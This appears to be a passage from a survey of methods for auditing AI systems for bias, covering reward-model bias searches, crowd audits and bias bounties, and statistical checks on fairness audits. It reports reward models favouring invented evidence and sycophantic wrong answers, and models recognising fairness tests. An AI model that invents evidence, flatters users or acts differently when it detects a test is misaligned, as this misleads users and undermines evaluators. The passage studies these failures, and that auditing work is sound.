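Two of the ten attributes, gathering evidence and mistakes that get people caught, are less certain than the others. The final test required pairs from at least two rewriting models to show the effect on the reward and pairs from at least two to show the judge's preference against the attribute, but not necessarily the same two. For these attributes, only GPT-5-mini's pairs clearly showed both. The search had used GPT-5-mini's pairs to select attributes, so it may have selected side effects of how that model rewrites.

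One of the seven candidates that failed was ending with "Hope this helps!", which raised the reward by about 0.9 even though the judge had no preference.

The unsourced quotations led the researchers to a broader bias. In one example, the original answer was that a change to a video game couldn't be confirmed, and the edited answer added an invented statement from the game's developer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model rewarded invented details in general, so they wrote that attribute themselves and tested it on the same topic. Subtly false details raised the reward by 2.52, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred, while the judge preferred them only 16% of the time. A language model trained on these rewards could learn to invent evidence instead of answering that it lacks the information. The search had found only a special case of this bias, so an auditor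 should read the pairs and consider what else they have in common.

### Whether the rounds help, and what the search misses

Wang and colleagues tested whether refining the guesses helps by comparing it with best-of-N search, which proposes all 320 attributes at once and keeps the best. They also tried an intermediate version with fewer rounds and more variations per round. The version with the most rounds did best and best-of-N did worst. However, they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any results, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

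A separate experiment measured how often the language model proposes a planted bias in the first step. The researchers adjusted the rewards to favour answers that opened with a word such as "Sure", had section headings, or contained lists. The model often proposed the right attribute even when random noise in the rewards was much larger than the planted effect. This is only limited evidence that it can detect a bias, because it may list any conspicuous feature, whether or not the feature predicts the reward. It proposed the right attribute least often when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had that attribute.

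That weakness is the best argument for searching in several rounds. Triple spaces appeared in none of the sampled answers, so no language model could have noticed them, and the search found them only by varying an earlier guess. But a language model in training may never write triple spaces either, so it would never be rewarded for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not pick up a bias in the reward model it is trained on.

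### When the judge has the same bias

This search defines bias as disagreement between two models, the reward model and the judge. Suppose both prefer a confident tone, even when the answer is wrong. The bias strength for confidence would be positive, but the judge would prefer the confident answers more than half the time, so the search would discard the attribute. The researchers' manual check can't recover it, because they see only the attributes the search keeps.

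Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, as long as the judge is capable and broadly shares human values. This is plausible for triple spaces, but other research suggests that capable models tend to be wrong together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A panel of several judges would therefore help less than it seems to. For example, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models and people rated the same answers for verbosity. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of the answer, compared with 0.44 for the people's ratings.

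An auditor can search the judge for biases as well. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) did this with questions that have an objectively correct answer. They rewrote the wrong answers to include a suspected bias, such as an emphasis on novelty, and checked whether the judge now chose them more often. They also had the judge explain its mistakes, and a second model used these explanations to propose further biases. Across seven small judges, the rewritten answers raised the average error rate from about 42% to 49%, where guessing would give 50%. The method keeps any candidate that raises the error rate, without a significance test, so some of the 14 to 48 biases it found per judge may be due to chance. Small judges are also easier to mislead than the one Wang and colleagues used.

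### When the judge is too strict

The judge can also penalize something reasonable. The largest effect in the table is for suggesting that the user see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. For a frightened user who believes that someone is watching them, this may be the most useful sentence in the answer. But in the published examples, the users ask about contrails, a stolen election and whether the rapper Tupac is still alive, and none of them mentions distress. Some people would find the suggestion insulting in those cases, and the judge preferred the answer without it about four times in five. The suggestion may therefore be good advice for some people who write such prompts and condescending to others, and an average over the topic can't separate the two groups.

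It is also unclear which feature of these answers raises the reward. Several of the originals are refusals of only a few words, and adding any considerate sentence might raise their reward. An auditor could check this by adding a different sentence of the same length, such as an offer to discuss the evidence. If the reward rises just as much, the bias is against curt refusals and has little to do with mental health. Steps for reporting unethical behaviour need the same check, and could be useful to someone having second thoughts.

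The researchers decided which candidates were undesirable and published examples so that readers could disagree. For a reward model that will shape answers to people in distress, it would be better to show the pairs to clinicians and people who have experienced such distress.

### Writing down the reward model's criteria

At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, left the judgement of what is undesirable to whoever reads the results. Their method, ARGO, searches for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, that makes a language model choose the same answers as the reward model. For each pair, the reward model and the language model both give a probability that the first answer is better. The search minimises

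average of KL(reward model's probability, language model's probability)

where KL is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they match. One model writes rubrics, another grades pairs of answers with each of them, and reinforcement learning makes rubrics that score well more likely. The search also uses earlier attempts to rewrite the instructions for the next ones.

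The team applied this to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The first model's rubric rewards sounding confident, accepting the user's premise, and providing usable content such as code or lists "even if minor inaccuracies" occur. The second model's rubric penalises invented details and long lists of options. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so their tastes may explain only part of the difference. In a separate test on web pages, the reward model scored a page with a better layout higher even though its buttons didn't work.

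For ordinary users, the best rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Rubrics trained directly on people's choices reached about 64%, probably because those choices are noisier. The remaining quarter of the reward model's choices could depend on cues that no rubric mentions. Each criterion is also only a candidate, because the method doesn't edit the answers and so can't rule out that the criterion merely accompanies the real cue.

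This method is also vulnerable to shared biases. If the language model that applies the rubric already prefers long answers, it will reproduce a reward model's preference for them even if the rubric doesn't mention length. An auditor could look for such omissions by running the language model without a rubric and checking which of the reward model's preferences it still reproduces.

### Human choices and known answers as the standard

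*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another, and tested each explanation by editing both answers. If the explanation is that the higher-scoring answer responds directly to the question, then adding a direct response to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower its reward. In one example, a user asked why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the lower-scoring answer raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03, and removing the direct denial from the higher-scoring one lowered its reward from 7.06 to 5.75. The paper then trained the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests over those that didn't.

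For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's explanations passed both tests on new pairs, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and 21% of those from an earlier method with a fixed list of attributes. A change of any size counted as a success, so an edit that moved the reward at random could pass both tests about a quarter of the time.

To find biases, He and colleagues looked at pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice, and kept the explanations that passed both tests. For one model, 50 pairs yielded six biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, covering more than the user asked, decisive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. The method doesn't rely on a language model's values at the start, although GPT-5.5 filtered the final list. It would miss any bias that the human raters share, such as a liking for flattery.

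The biases were useful for correcting the model. The researchers added each one to answers that people had rejected, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. This raised its score on a test of resistance to such manipulation from 70.2 to 78.7, but the same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain did not depend on the biases. The biases helped more on the benchmark from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which covers 12 types of bias. Training with them raised that score from 69.0 to 74.5, while ordinary data raised it to 70.1.

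Questions with known answers can reveal some biases without human or machine judges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used them in pre-specified tests of five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B. All five still had length biases, but not always in the expected direction. An older model favoured long answers to mathematics problems, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised correct answers for being long. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. The models also favoured certain positions in a list of options.

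For these three biases, the researchers tried a simple correction. They average the model's internal activity over examples with the cue and over examples without it, and take the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then remove that direction from the activity h before the model computes the reward:

corrected h = h − (p · h)p

This reduced the length and uncertainty biases substantially, and the position bias in three of the models. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

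The correction did not work for sycophancy. The researchers took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time (31% for Skywork-V2-8B). Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depended slightly on how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. The researchers expect a simple correction to fail here too, because style is entangled with content.

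## Letting users and crowds search for harmful behaviour

When auditors or language models propose the faults to test for, the tests can miss any fault they don't propose. One team spent months reducing gender and racial bias in its image captioning system, and learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues "churches". Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, cite this case to argue that users can find faults that developers miss, because users try a system in situations nobody planned for and recognise harms from their own lives. Some users do this unprompted, while others need a tool that helps them search or a contest that pays them for what they find.

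### Twitter's photo previews

Shen and colleagues studied 15 cases of everyday auditing, in which people detect and investigate a system's faults through ordinary use. They describe four phases: someone notices a problem, tells others, tests possible explanations with them, and presses for a remedy.

In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague to show that the video service Zoom had failed to recognise the colleague's face. Twitter's automatic preview cropped the colleague out. The user posted a mirror image, and the preview again showed only him. Others put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long picture, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie explained the result, users swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell.

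These were counterfactual pairs, made by people who mostly had no expertise in machine learning. The pairs ruled out position and tie colour as explanations in those photographs, but not differences in lighting or expression. So users then varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and also tried images of dogs.

Twitter said it had tested its image-cropping software for bias before using it. According to *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), the software predicted where people would look by scoring each point on a grid, and used the scores to choose the crop. Twitter's later study confirmed that the model did not treat everyone fairly, and in May 2021 the company began showing standard photographs uncropped in its mobile timeline (Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*).

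The public tests could not show how strong the bias was, because people are more likely to share a striking result. Suppose 1,000 users each test five pairs of faces on software that picks a face at random. About 1,000/2⁵ = 31 of them will see it pick the lighter face all five times, and their posts may be the ones that spread. Attention also varies for reasons unrelated to the harm. In January 2019 a user had pointed out that a preview cut off two women's heads but neither of the two men's. Few people joined in, and the complaint had little effect.

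### Complaints that need a comparison

Some outputs are unacceptable even if they happen only once, as when Google Photos labelled Black people "gorillas". Other complaints depend on a comparison, which users can't always make. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question found that the site displayed a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could repeat that test, and the site later lowered the minimum to 1. Small businesses suspected that Yelp hid their good reviews if they refused to buy advertising, but they couldn't test this by changing only the advertising while keeping the business and its reviews the same. They filed almost 700 lawsuits, none of which succeeded.

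The most prominent recent case is closer to Yelp's. In November 2025, women on LinkedIn changed their names or gender settings to male to see whether more people would see their posts. One reported an 818% rise over the previous seven days (Fortune, 2025). Another reported a 400% rise, but she had also rewritten her posts in language that research associates with men (Women's Agenda, *Women on LinkedIn see engagement spike after switching profiles to ‘male’*). A third posted about the change itself, and her critics told TechFinitive that the topic explained her success. She replied that her older posts were also doing better.

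LinkedIn answered that its systems don't use age, race or gender to decide who sees a post, and that it had tested some of the posts in question (Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*). But a system that doesn't use gender can still rely on a writing style that correlates with it. Carol Kulik, who studies workplaces, told The Washington Post that she believed the company but that its algorithm would of course be sensitive to gendered language (*Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*).

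The women's reports are a good reason to investigate, but they don't identify a cue that affects reach. Reach varies from week to week, so someone who switches after a bad week will probably see an improvement anyway. A stronger test would randomly choose half of 200 volunteers to change only their gender setting, then compare how much each half's reach changed over the same week. A second trial could vary the writing style.

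### IndieLabel: auditing a filter from 20 ratings

Someone who suspects that a comment filter treats their community badly would normally have to rate thousands of comments to show a pattern. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel that needs only about 20. They tried it on Perspective API, which publishers use to flag toxic comments. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps:

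1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The selection includes extra comments near the borderline.
2. The tool predicts how the user would rate all the other comments. It can do this because the filter's training data record how individual people rated the same comments, so it can learn from the ones whose ratings resemble the user's. This takes about 30 seconds.
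3. The user picks a topic or types in some words, and a chart shows where the filter agrees and disagrees with the user's predicted ratings.
4. The user reads the comments, selects examples and writes a report for the developers. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool and found problems that experts had already reported, as well as others that had received little attention. Perspective API let through veiled forms of hate, and it flagged slurs reclaimed by the groups they once targeted. Stanford HAI doesn't mention any change to the filter as a result.

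Some of the disagreements on the chart will come from errors in the tool's predictions, so the user has to read the comments before reporting them. Even a real disagreement with one person is not necessarily a fault. Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed everywhere. The tool can show developers that users disagree, but the developers still have to choose a rule.

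IndieLabel also needs a collection of inputs to search, but a chatbot accepts almost any input. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) notes that no fixed group of auditors can cover every possible input, and that people find inventing harmful prompts a burden. It proposes sharing the work with AI agents. The proposal builds on WeAudit, a platform where users investigate and discuss a system's outputs together. In a several-week field study, WeAudit's users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and practitioners considered their reports specific enough to act on.

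*MonitrLLM* (2026) has communities collect their real conversations with chatbots instead of using invented prompts, along with what each person wanted and whether they felt they got it. Real conversations may become more important as chatbots adapt to individual users. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how someone uses a personalised system.

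### Contests with rewards

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws. A bias bounty applies the same idea to harmful behaviour. An organiser provides a model or dataset, entrants submit faults with evidence, and judges reward the best reports. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found only five such programmes, all run by American organisations, in a search that ended in November 2024.

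Twitter held the first algorithmic bias bounty in August 2021. It gave entrants its image-cropping model and code, and one week to find harms beyond those in its own study. Each entry had to explain the harm and include code that reproduced it. Four judges gave points for the type of harm and multiplied them by factors such as severity and the number of people affected.

The winner used counterfactuals to show that the model preferred slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. Other prizewinners found that it rarely chose people with white hair as the focus of a group photograph, favoured English over Arabic script in memes, and preferred emojis with lighter skin. Twitter acknowledged that the entries covered groups its own study had not addressed, such as elderly people and people with disabilities. The company had already begun to phase out automatic cropping three months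 before the contest, but it said it would use the contest's scoring system in its internal risk assessments.

In 2024, the US Department of Defense ran a contest on a language model and told entrants they needed no coding experience. The winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, with answers such as "yes, sir!" In October and November 2025, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a contest on how well video-conferencing tools and emotion recognition serve neurodivergent people, according to its *Programs and services*.

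A contest's scoring rules can steer entrants away from some harms. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful algorithms, pointed out that Twitter's rules rewarded finding harms to large groups, which discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small ones, such as trans people.

Kucenko and colleagues describe a design by Globus-Harris and colleagues in which a computer can check the reports. Each report contains a rule that defines a subgroup, and a model that does better on that subgroup than the current one. The organiser tests both on held-out data and, if the improvement is real, uses the new model for that subgroup. If a subgroup makes up 5% of cases and the new model cuts its error rate from 40% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point. An organiser who starts with an error rate of 8% and pays $1,000 for each point of reduction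 can owe at most $8,000.

In a trial with 83 students, teams that combined their own analysis with automated search did better than those that relied on algorithms alone. But this design again pays little for small groups and nothing for exposing a correlation that makes the model more accurate, such as the lender's use of an applicant's tone.

### The Crowd-Audited Atlas

Users and contest entrants investigate what interests them. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically and then asked a crowd which findings mattered. They started with the American Time Use Survey, which sorts what Americans do all day into 17 broad categories and 465 activities. After removing unsuitable entries, they paired 268 activities with each of three demographic dimensions (race, gender identity and political ideology), which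 gave 804 pairings.

For each pairing, the language model GPT-5.4 wrote an everyday situation with two reasonable actions. It then generated 20 personas for each group and chose an action as each persona. Disparity is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of choosing a given action. In one scenario, a stranger tries the door handle, and the persona can speak through the doorbell or set off a siren. Sixteen of the 20 female personas, 11 of the non-binary personas and 3 of the male personas chose the siren, so the disparity is 16/20 − 3/20 = 0.65.

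The researchers kept scenarios with a statistically significant disparity. They removed 26 whose wording revealed the dimension being tested and three that were incoherent. The remaining 506 scenarios cover all 17 categories. In nearly half of them, every persona in at least one group made the same choice.

Some patterns recurred across unrelated activities. Non-binary personas tended to choose privacy, and very conservative ones preferred paper to screens. In 20 cases that offered both a formal channel, such as an online booking, and an informal one, such as a text message, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian personas.

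### Why 506 cases give no rate of bias

The search was adaptive. When a scenario showed no significant disparity, GPT-5.4 received the result and wrote a new scenario aimed at producing a larger difference. Because GPT-5.4 was looking for disparities, the resulting rate of 63% (506 of 804) does not measure how common they are in situations people actually meet.

The researchers also did not correct the p-values for repeated attempts. With three attempts at the 5% threshold, a pairing with no real disparity has up to a 1 − 0.95³ = 14% chance of a false alarm, or about 115 of the 804. Chance can also produce large gaps between groups of 20. If six racial groups all had a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest observed rates would still differ by about 28 percentage points on average. Keeping only the significant results tends to exaggerate the gaps further.

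False alarms are unlikely to explain most of the atlas, since 506 is far more than 115. The researchers also reran 306 cases with two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The groups' choices followed a broadly similar order in 92.8% and 94.1% of cases, but the models agreed with GPT-5.4 on which two groups differed most in only about 53% of cases.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three models used the same personas. GPT-5.4 wrote each persona knowing the person's group, and was told to address a question about the coming decision. For a scenario about the census, the question was how the person approaches a required form that is available both online and on paper. If GPT-5.4 wrote that a very conservative man distrusts online forms, any competent model would have him wait for the paper one. Much of the disparity may therefore arise when GPT-5.4 writes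 the personas.

That matters for researchers who use such personas to simulate the public. Its implications for a personal assistant that knows its user's race are less clear. An auditor could test them by keeping each persona's description fixed and changing only the group.

### What made people want a case reviewed

Alexander and colleagues recruited 500 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw pairs of cases and chose which one deserved priority for a review of AI bias. They made 8,010 choices about 306 cases, with equal numbers from every activity category and demographic dimension. The researchers turned the choices into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, which reward models also use for pairs of answers.

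| Scenario | Largest difference between groups | Priority (1 to 306) |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a conversation before a job interview | Pacific Islander 65%, white and Asian 0% | 1 |
| Setting off a siren when a stranger tries the door | Female 80%, male 15% | 29 |
| Completing the census online | Very conservative 25%, all others 100% | 41 |
| Making one's own name tag | Non-binary 100%, male 50% | 276 |
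| Visiting the welcome tent at a fishing tournament | Native American 85%, Hispanic 20% | 278 |
| Reading a child the extra page at bedtime | Very conservative 85%, liberal 40% | 306 |

The size of the disparity had little influence on its priority. The job interview and the fishing tournament both had a racial gap of 65 points, yet they ranked 1st and 278th. Larger gaps received higher priority only for political ideology, where the correlation was just 0.26. The category of activity explained only 6.4% of the variation, although participants most often said they had chosen based on the situation.

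People prioritised decisions with higher stakes and cases where everyone in a group chose the same action. Some also said they favoured situations that affect many people. One preferred a case about meals to one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats". Cases about gender identity ranked lowest on average, even when a group's choices were unanimous. Together, the measured factors explained 30% of the variation.

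The ranking is imprecise. Different people who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, which is what would happen if a typical pair split opinion 62 to 38. The researchers could confidently place 36 cases above average and 34 below. When they shuffled the choices at random, an average of 17 cases still passed that test, so perhaps a quarter of the 70 passed by chance.

### When a stereotype seems realistic

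The explanations show the main weakness of asking a crowd. The researchers analysed 451 explanations from 88 participants. Many people read the simulated choices as claims about real groups and asked whether those claims were plausible. If they thought a group's identity should not matter, they objected to the disparity as stereotyping or arbitrary. If they thought it could matter, they objected to disparities that surprised them and tended to accept those that matched their expectations.

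On the siren, one participant complained that the AI made women seem "scared of anyone ringing the doorbell", while another thought "it definitely fits that a woman would choose to use the siren". A third accepted a case about childcare because "Men are normally more handsoff". Some participants also flagged disparities because they contradicted a stereotype. When male personas called caregivers more often than female personas, one person thought the numbers must be wrong because women are more attentive to children.

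Only 13 explanations, from eight people, openly used a stereotype to endorse a disparity, but the true number may be higher. Participants usually explained why they had chosen a case, and only 13 of the 451 explanations were about the rejected case alone, so someone who passed over a disparity because it seemed natural would rarely have mentioned it. Participants may have given the gender cases low priority for this reason, since several found it believable that non-binary people would seek privacy, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

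A larger crowd would not solve this, because a stereotype that most people share would still win the vote. A judge that shares a reward model's bias has the same problem. Alexander and colleagues recommend recruiting people from the groups portrayed and keeping dissenting opinions alongside the ranking. They also suggest asking a different question, such as whether participants would want an AI agent to make decisions for them based on their race, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the stereotype seems accurate.

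### Who takes part, and what it costs them

A contest open to everyone can still favour experts. Kucenko and colleagues found that most winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. Paid crowds are easier to recruit, but *Whose Knowledge Counts?* warns that existing crowdwork platforms may not produce the best audits. The atlas's participants were 54% white and included about twice as many liberals as conservatives. An auditor studying how a filter treats reclaimed slurs should recruit people who use those words.

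The atlas paid every participant $3, or about $19 an hour, regardless of what they chose. Twitter's contest divided $7,000 among five winners. About 25 other entrants received nothing, as did the users who had exposed the cropping problem a year earlier. Larger prizes could attract more people, but also more careless reports. Shen and colleagues add that payment might weaken the motives that lead people to audit for free. Paying for time seems fairer when an organiser asks affected people to search, since a careful search that finds nothing is also useful.

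Searching for harmful behaviour can harm the people who do it. Humane Intelligence barred beginners from its contest on extremist propaganda because of the material. In a workshop on bias bounties, queer participants worried about exposure to abuse and about reports that might reveal someone's sexuality. Organisers can reduce these risks by letting people report anonymously, warning them about the content and allowing them to skip it without losing pay.

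Reports also need someone to check them and someone with the power to act on them. A useful report includes the exact input, the output, the date and the comparison that suggests a fault, so that another person can repeat the test. If the report describes a pattern, an auditor can build counterfactual pairs from it. Companies may hesitate to invite reports because sorting them takes work and publishing them can damage the company's reputation. As of November 2024, Kucenko and colleagues had found no company besides Twitter that had run a public bounty on its own product. Twitter's bounty was also fairly safe for the company. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* notes that Twitter opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, not the one that selects posts or matches users to advertisements.

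A fault that a company has fixed can return. Google announced in 2020 that it had corrected its translation system's tendency to assign stereotyped genders to professions when translating from languages without gendered pronouns. The next year, users found the same tendency in other languages. A company that keeps users' reports as permanent tests, and translates them into every language it supports, is more likely to notice such a recurrence before its users do.

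## Checking the audit before trusting its result

Auditors need to check the audit itself, because a test that is too small can miss a real bias and a flawed comparison can show one that doesn't exist. A September 2026 study is a useful example because the researchers ran most of the necessary checks, one of which revealed a mistake they had made.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 language models on requests for charitable aid. The models favoured minorities when rating the requests one at a time, but penalised some groups when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications in each field and put each one under 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Five models rated the applications from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on each, and ranked them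 in groups of four. Including follow-up tests, they sent the models 40,726 requests.

The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. They planned these four comparisons for each combination of three fields and three formats, 36 in total, and none was statistically significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

### Planting an effect of known size

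An auditor who finds no unintended correlations should show that the audit could have detected them. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

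The estimates rise with the size of the planted effect, but only the two largest can be distinguished from zero. The largest effect Lukk found in rankings was 0.067 positions, so recovering a planted disparity of 0.50 does little to show that the audit can detect effects that small. A planted effect should be about as large as the effect in dispute.

Adding a disparity to the results tests only the statistics, not whether the questions would bring out a bias in the model. Arcuschin and colleagues tested more of the process by instructing a model to be biased, but such instructions tend to produce unrealistically large effects. An auditor could combine the two approaches by sending a random 5% of requests to the instructed model and the rest to the ordinary one. If the instructions shift decisions by 60 percentage points, the shift across all requests should be about 3 points.

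### The smallest effect the audit could detect

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, the effect has to be at least

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

In Vohra and Ravikiran's first set of hiring rankings, the standard error was 0.090 positions, so the smallest detectable effect was 0.25, nearly four times Lukk's 0.067. Halving this limit takes about four times as many cases. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that when a fifth of paired yes-or-no decisions flip, an audit can detect a shift of 8.9 percentage points with 200 pairs and 4.4 points with 800.

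Failing to detect an effect also doesn't rule it out. To rule it out, an auditor can choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and run an equivalence test. If the whole 90% interval around the estimate lies within the margin, the data exclude an effect of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results, using 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings.

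| Test | Smallest detectable effect | Margin | Effect as large as the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | 0.064 | 0.090 | Excluded |
| Lending, rating | 0.042 | 0.090 | Excluded |
| Triage, rating | 0.026 | 0.090 | Excluded |
| Hiring, ranking (first sample) | 0.251 | 0.067 | Not excluded |
| Hiring, ranking (enlarged sample) | 0.074 | 0.067 | Excluded |
| Lending, ranking | 0.132 | 0.067 | Not excluded |
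| Triage, ranking | 0.232 | 0.067 | Not excluded |

The enlarged hiring sample gave an estimate of 0.008 positions, with a 90% interval from about −0.036 to 0.052. This was close enough to zero to exclude an effect slightly below the sample's detection limit. For lending and triage, the rankings are too imprecise to show whether an effect of the published size exists. The hiring result is also limited, because the margin of 0.067 came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, while the test that met it compared Black with white applicants.

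The ratings also do not show that the models ignored race. In lending, Black applicants scored 0.045 points higher than white applicants, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 400 tests, but the correction for 36 contrasts requires a result rarer than one in 720, so this difference did not survive it. The difference in hiring was similar, at 0.047 points. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that these figures fit a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants, about half the size of the one Lukk reported.

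### Changing the format and the order

When the four applications in a ranking were identical except for the applicants' race, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and the texts gave the models almost no other basis for ranking. When asked in a separate session what the request was for, the models also identified 89% of the rankings of either kind as a test of fairness or bias. These ties therefore don't show how a model treats race when applications also differ in other ways.

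Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used a disguised format, in which models ranked four applications of different quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position on the list. No single request reveals the comparison, but the auditor can recover it by combining many requests. The models never ranked all four applications equal, and they described only 2% of the requests as bias tests. When the researchers offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as a multiple-choice answer, that figure rose to 70%. It was 74% for similar rankings with no racial contrast, so offering the answer had prompted the models to choose it. Disguise can matter a good deal, since Lukk found disparities several times larger in disguised audits than in transparent ones.

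The rotation also cancels the effect of position. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. An auditor who always listed white applicants first could have mistaken this for a racial preference larger than the one Lukk had found. The estimated effect of position was larger than any demographic difference in the rankings, but the data don't establish that the true effect was larger.

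*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports much stronger effects of order. The study audited models that choose from a fixed set of answers, a type companies use for tasks such as routing requests and approving actions. Across 1,638,000 decisions, swapping two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of answers, depending on the model and the topic. Rerunning the questions in a different sequence changed about 0.5% of answers.

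In one test, the models had to say whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, so it identified the stereotypical sentence in 100% of cases when that sentence came first and in 0.5% when it came second. An auditor who tested only one order could have reported either extreme. The average is about 50%, which looks neutral. An audit should therefore report the result for each order as well as the average.

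The answer options in an audit can also hide a preference. Jev, a commercial model, abstained in 99.5% of ambiguous cases and so had a bias score near zero. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave a 64% probability to abstaining, 36% to the judge and 0% to the cook. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite another study in which removing the option to abstain turned abstentions into confident stereotyped choices. A company that plans to remove the option to abstain should also audit the model without that option.

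### Checking that only the cue changed

If an audit only swaps names, a program can confirm that the two texts in each pair are otherwise identical. Pairs that a language model has rewritten are harder to check. When Arcuschin and colleagues compared their automated check with a person's ratings of 75 pairs, the scores differed by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point scale, enough to change whether a pair passed. If 5% of the pairs have a flaw, a person who reads a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed pair.

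Even perfect edits can lead to a false result if the two groups' applications differ in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions to test whether the wording mattered. Under one new version, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones. But these tests paired each résumé with only some of the names, and Black names appeared more often on weaker résumés. The résumés shown with Black names had already averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those shown with white names.

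The estimated effect of the wording shrank from −0.32 to −0.01 when the researchers measured it on the same résumés. A new run that gave every résumé the same number of names from each group produced an estimate of +0.01. Other auditors can catch this mistake by scoring the applications without names and checking that the groups have the same average score.

### Repeating the audit on fresh data

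Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's original aid requests on their own five models. Both effects were in the published direction, at −0.064 positions and +0.193 rating points, but both intervals included zero. This is weak evidence that something about the aid requests, and not just the choice of models, produced the original result.

After seeing the first estimate, they also enlarged the hiring sample from 150 groups of four applications to 750, which made the ranking result precise enough to exclude the published effect. Adding data only when a result is unwelcome can bias the conclusion, so it matters that they fixed the margin beforehand and reported the extension separately. The new groups used new arrangements of names and positions but the same 12 résumés. A replication with résumés from real applicants would be a stronger test.

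### Why an automated search found effects that this audit did not

The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues found consistent preferences for women and minorities in models from 2025. Both studies cover hiring and lending but differ in almost everything else.

| | Automated search | September audit |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven from 2025 | Five newer ones |
| Applications | 1,336 for hiring, 2,500 for loans | 12 in each field |
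| Edits | Names, pronouns, affiliations and explicit statements | Names only |
| Prompt | A professional role and a request for analysis | A short instruction to return only numbers |
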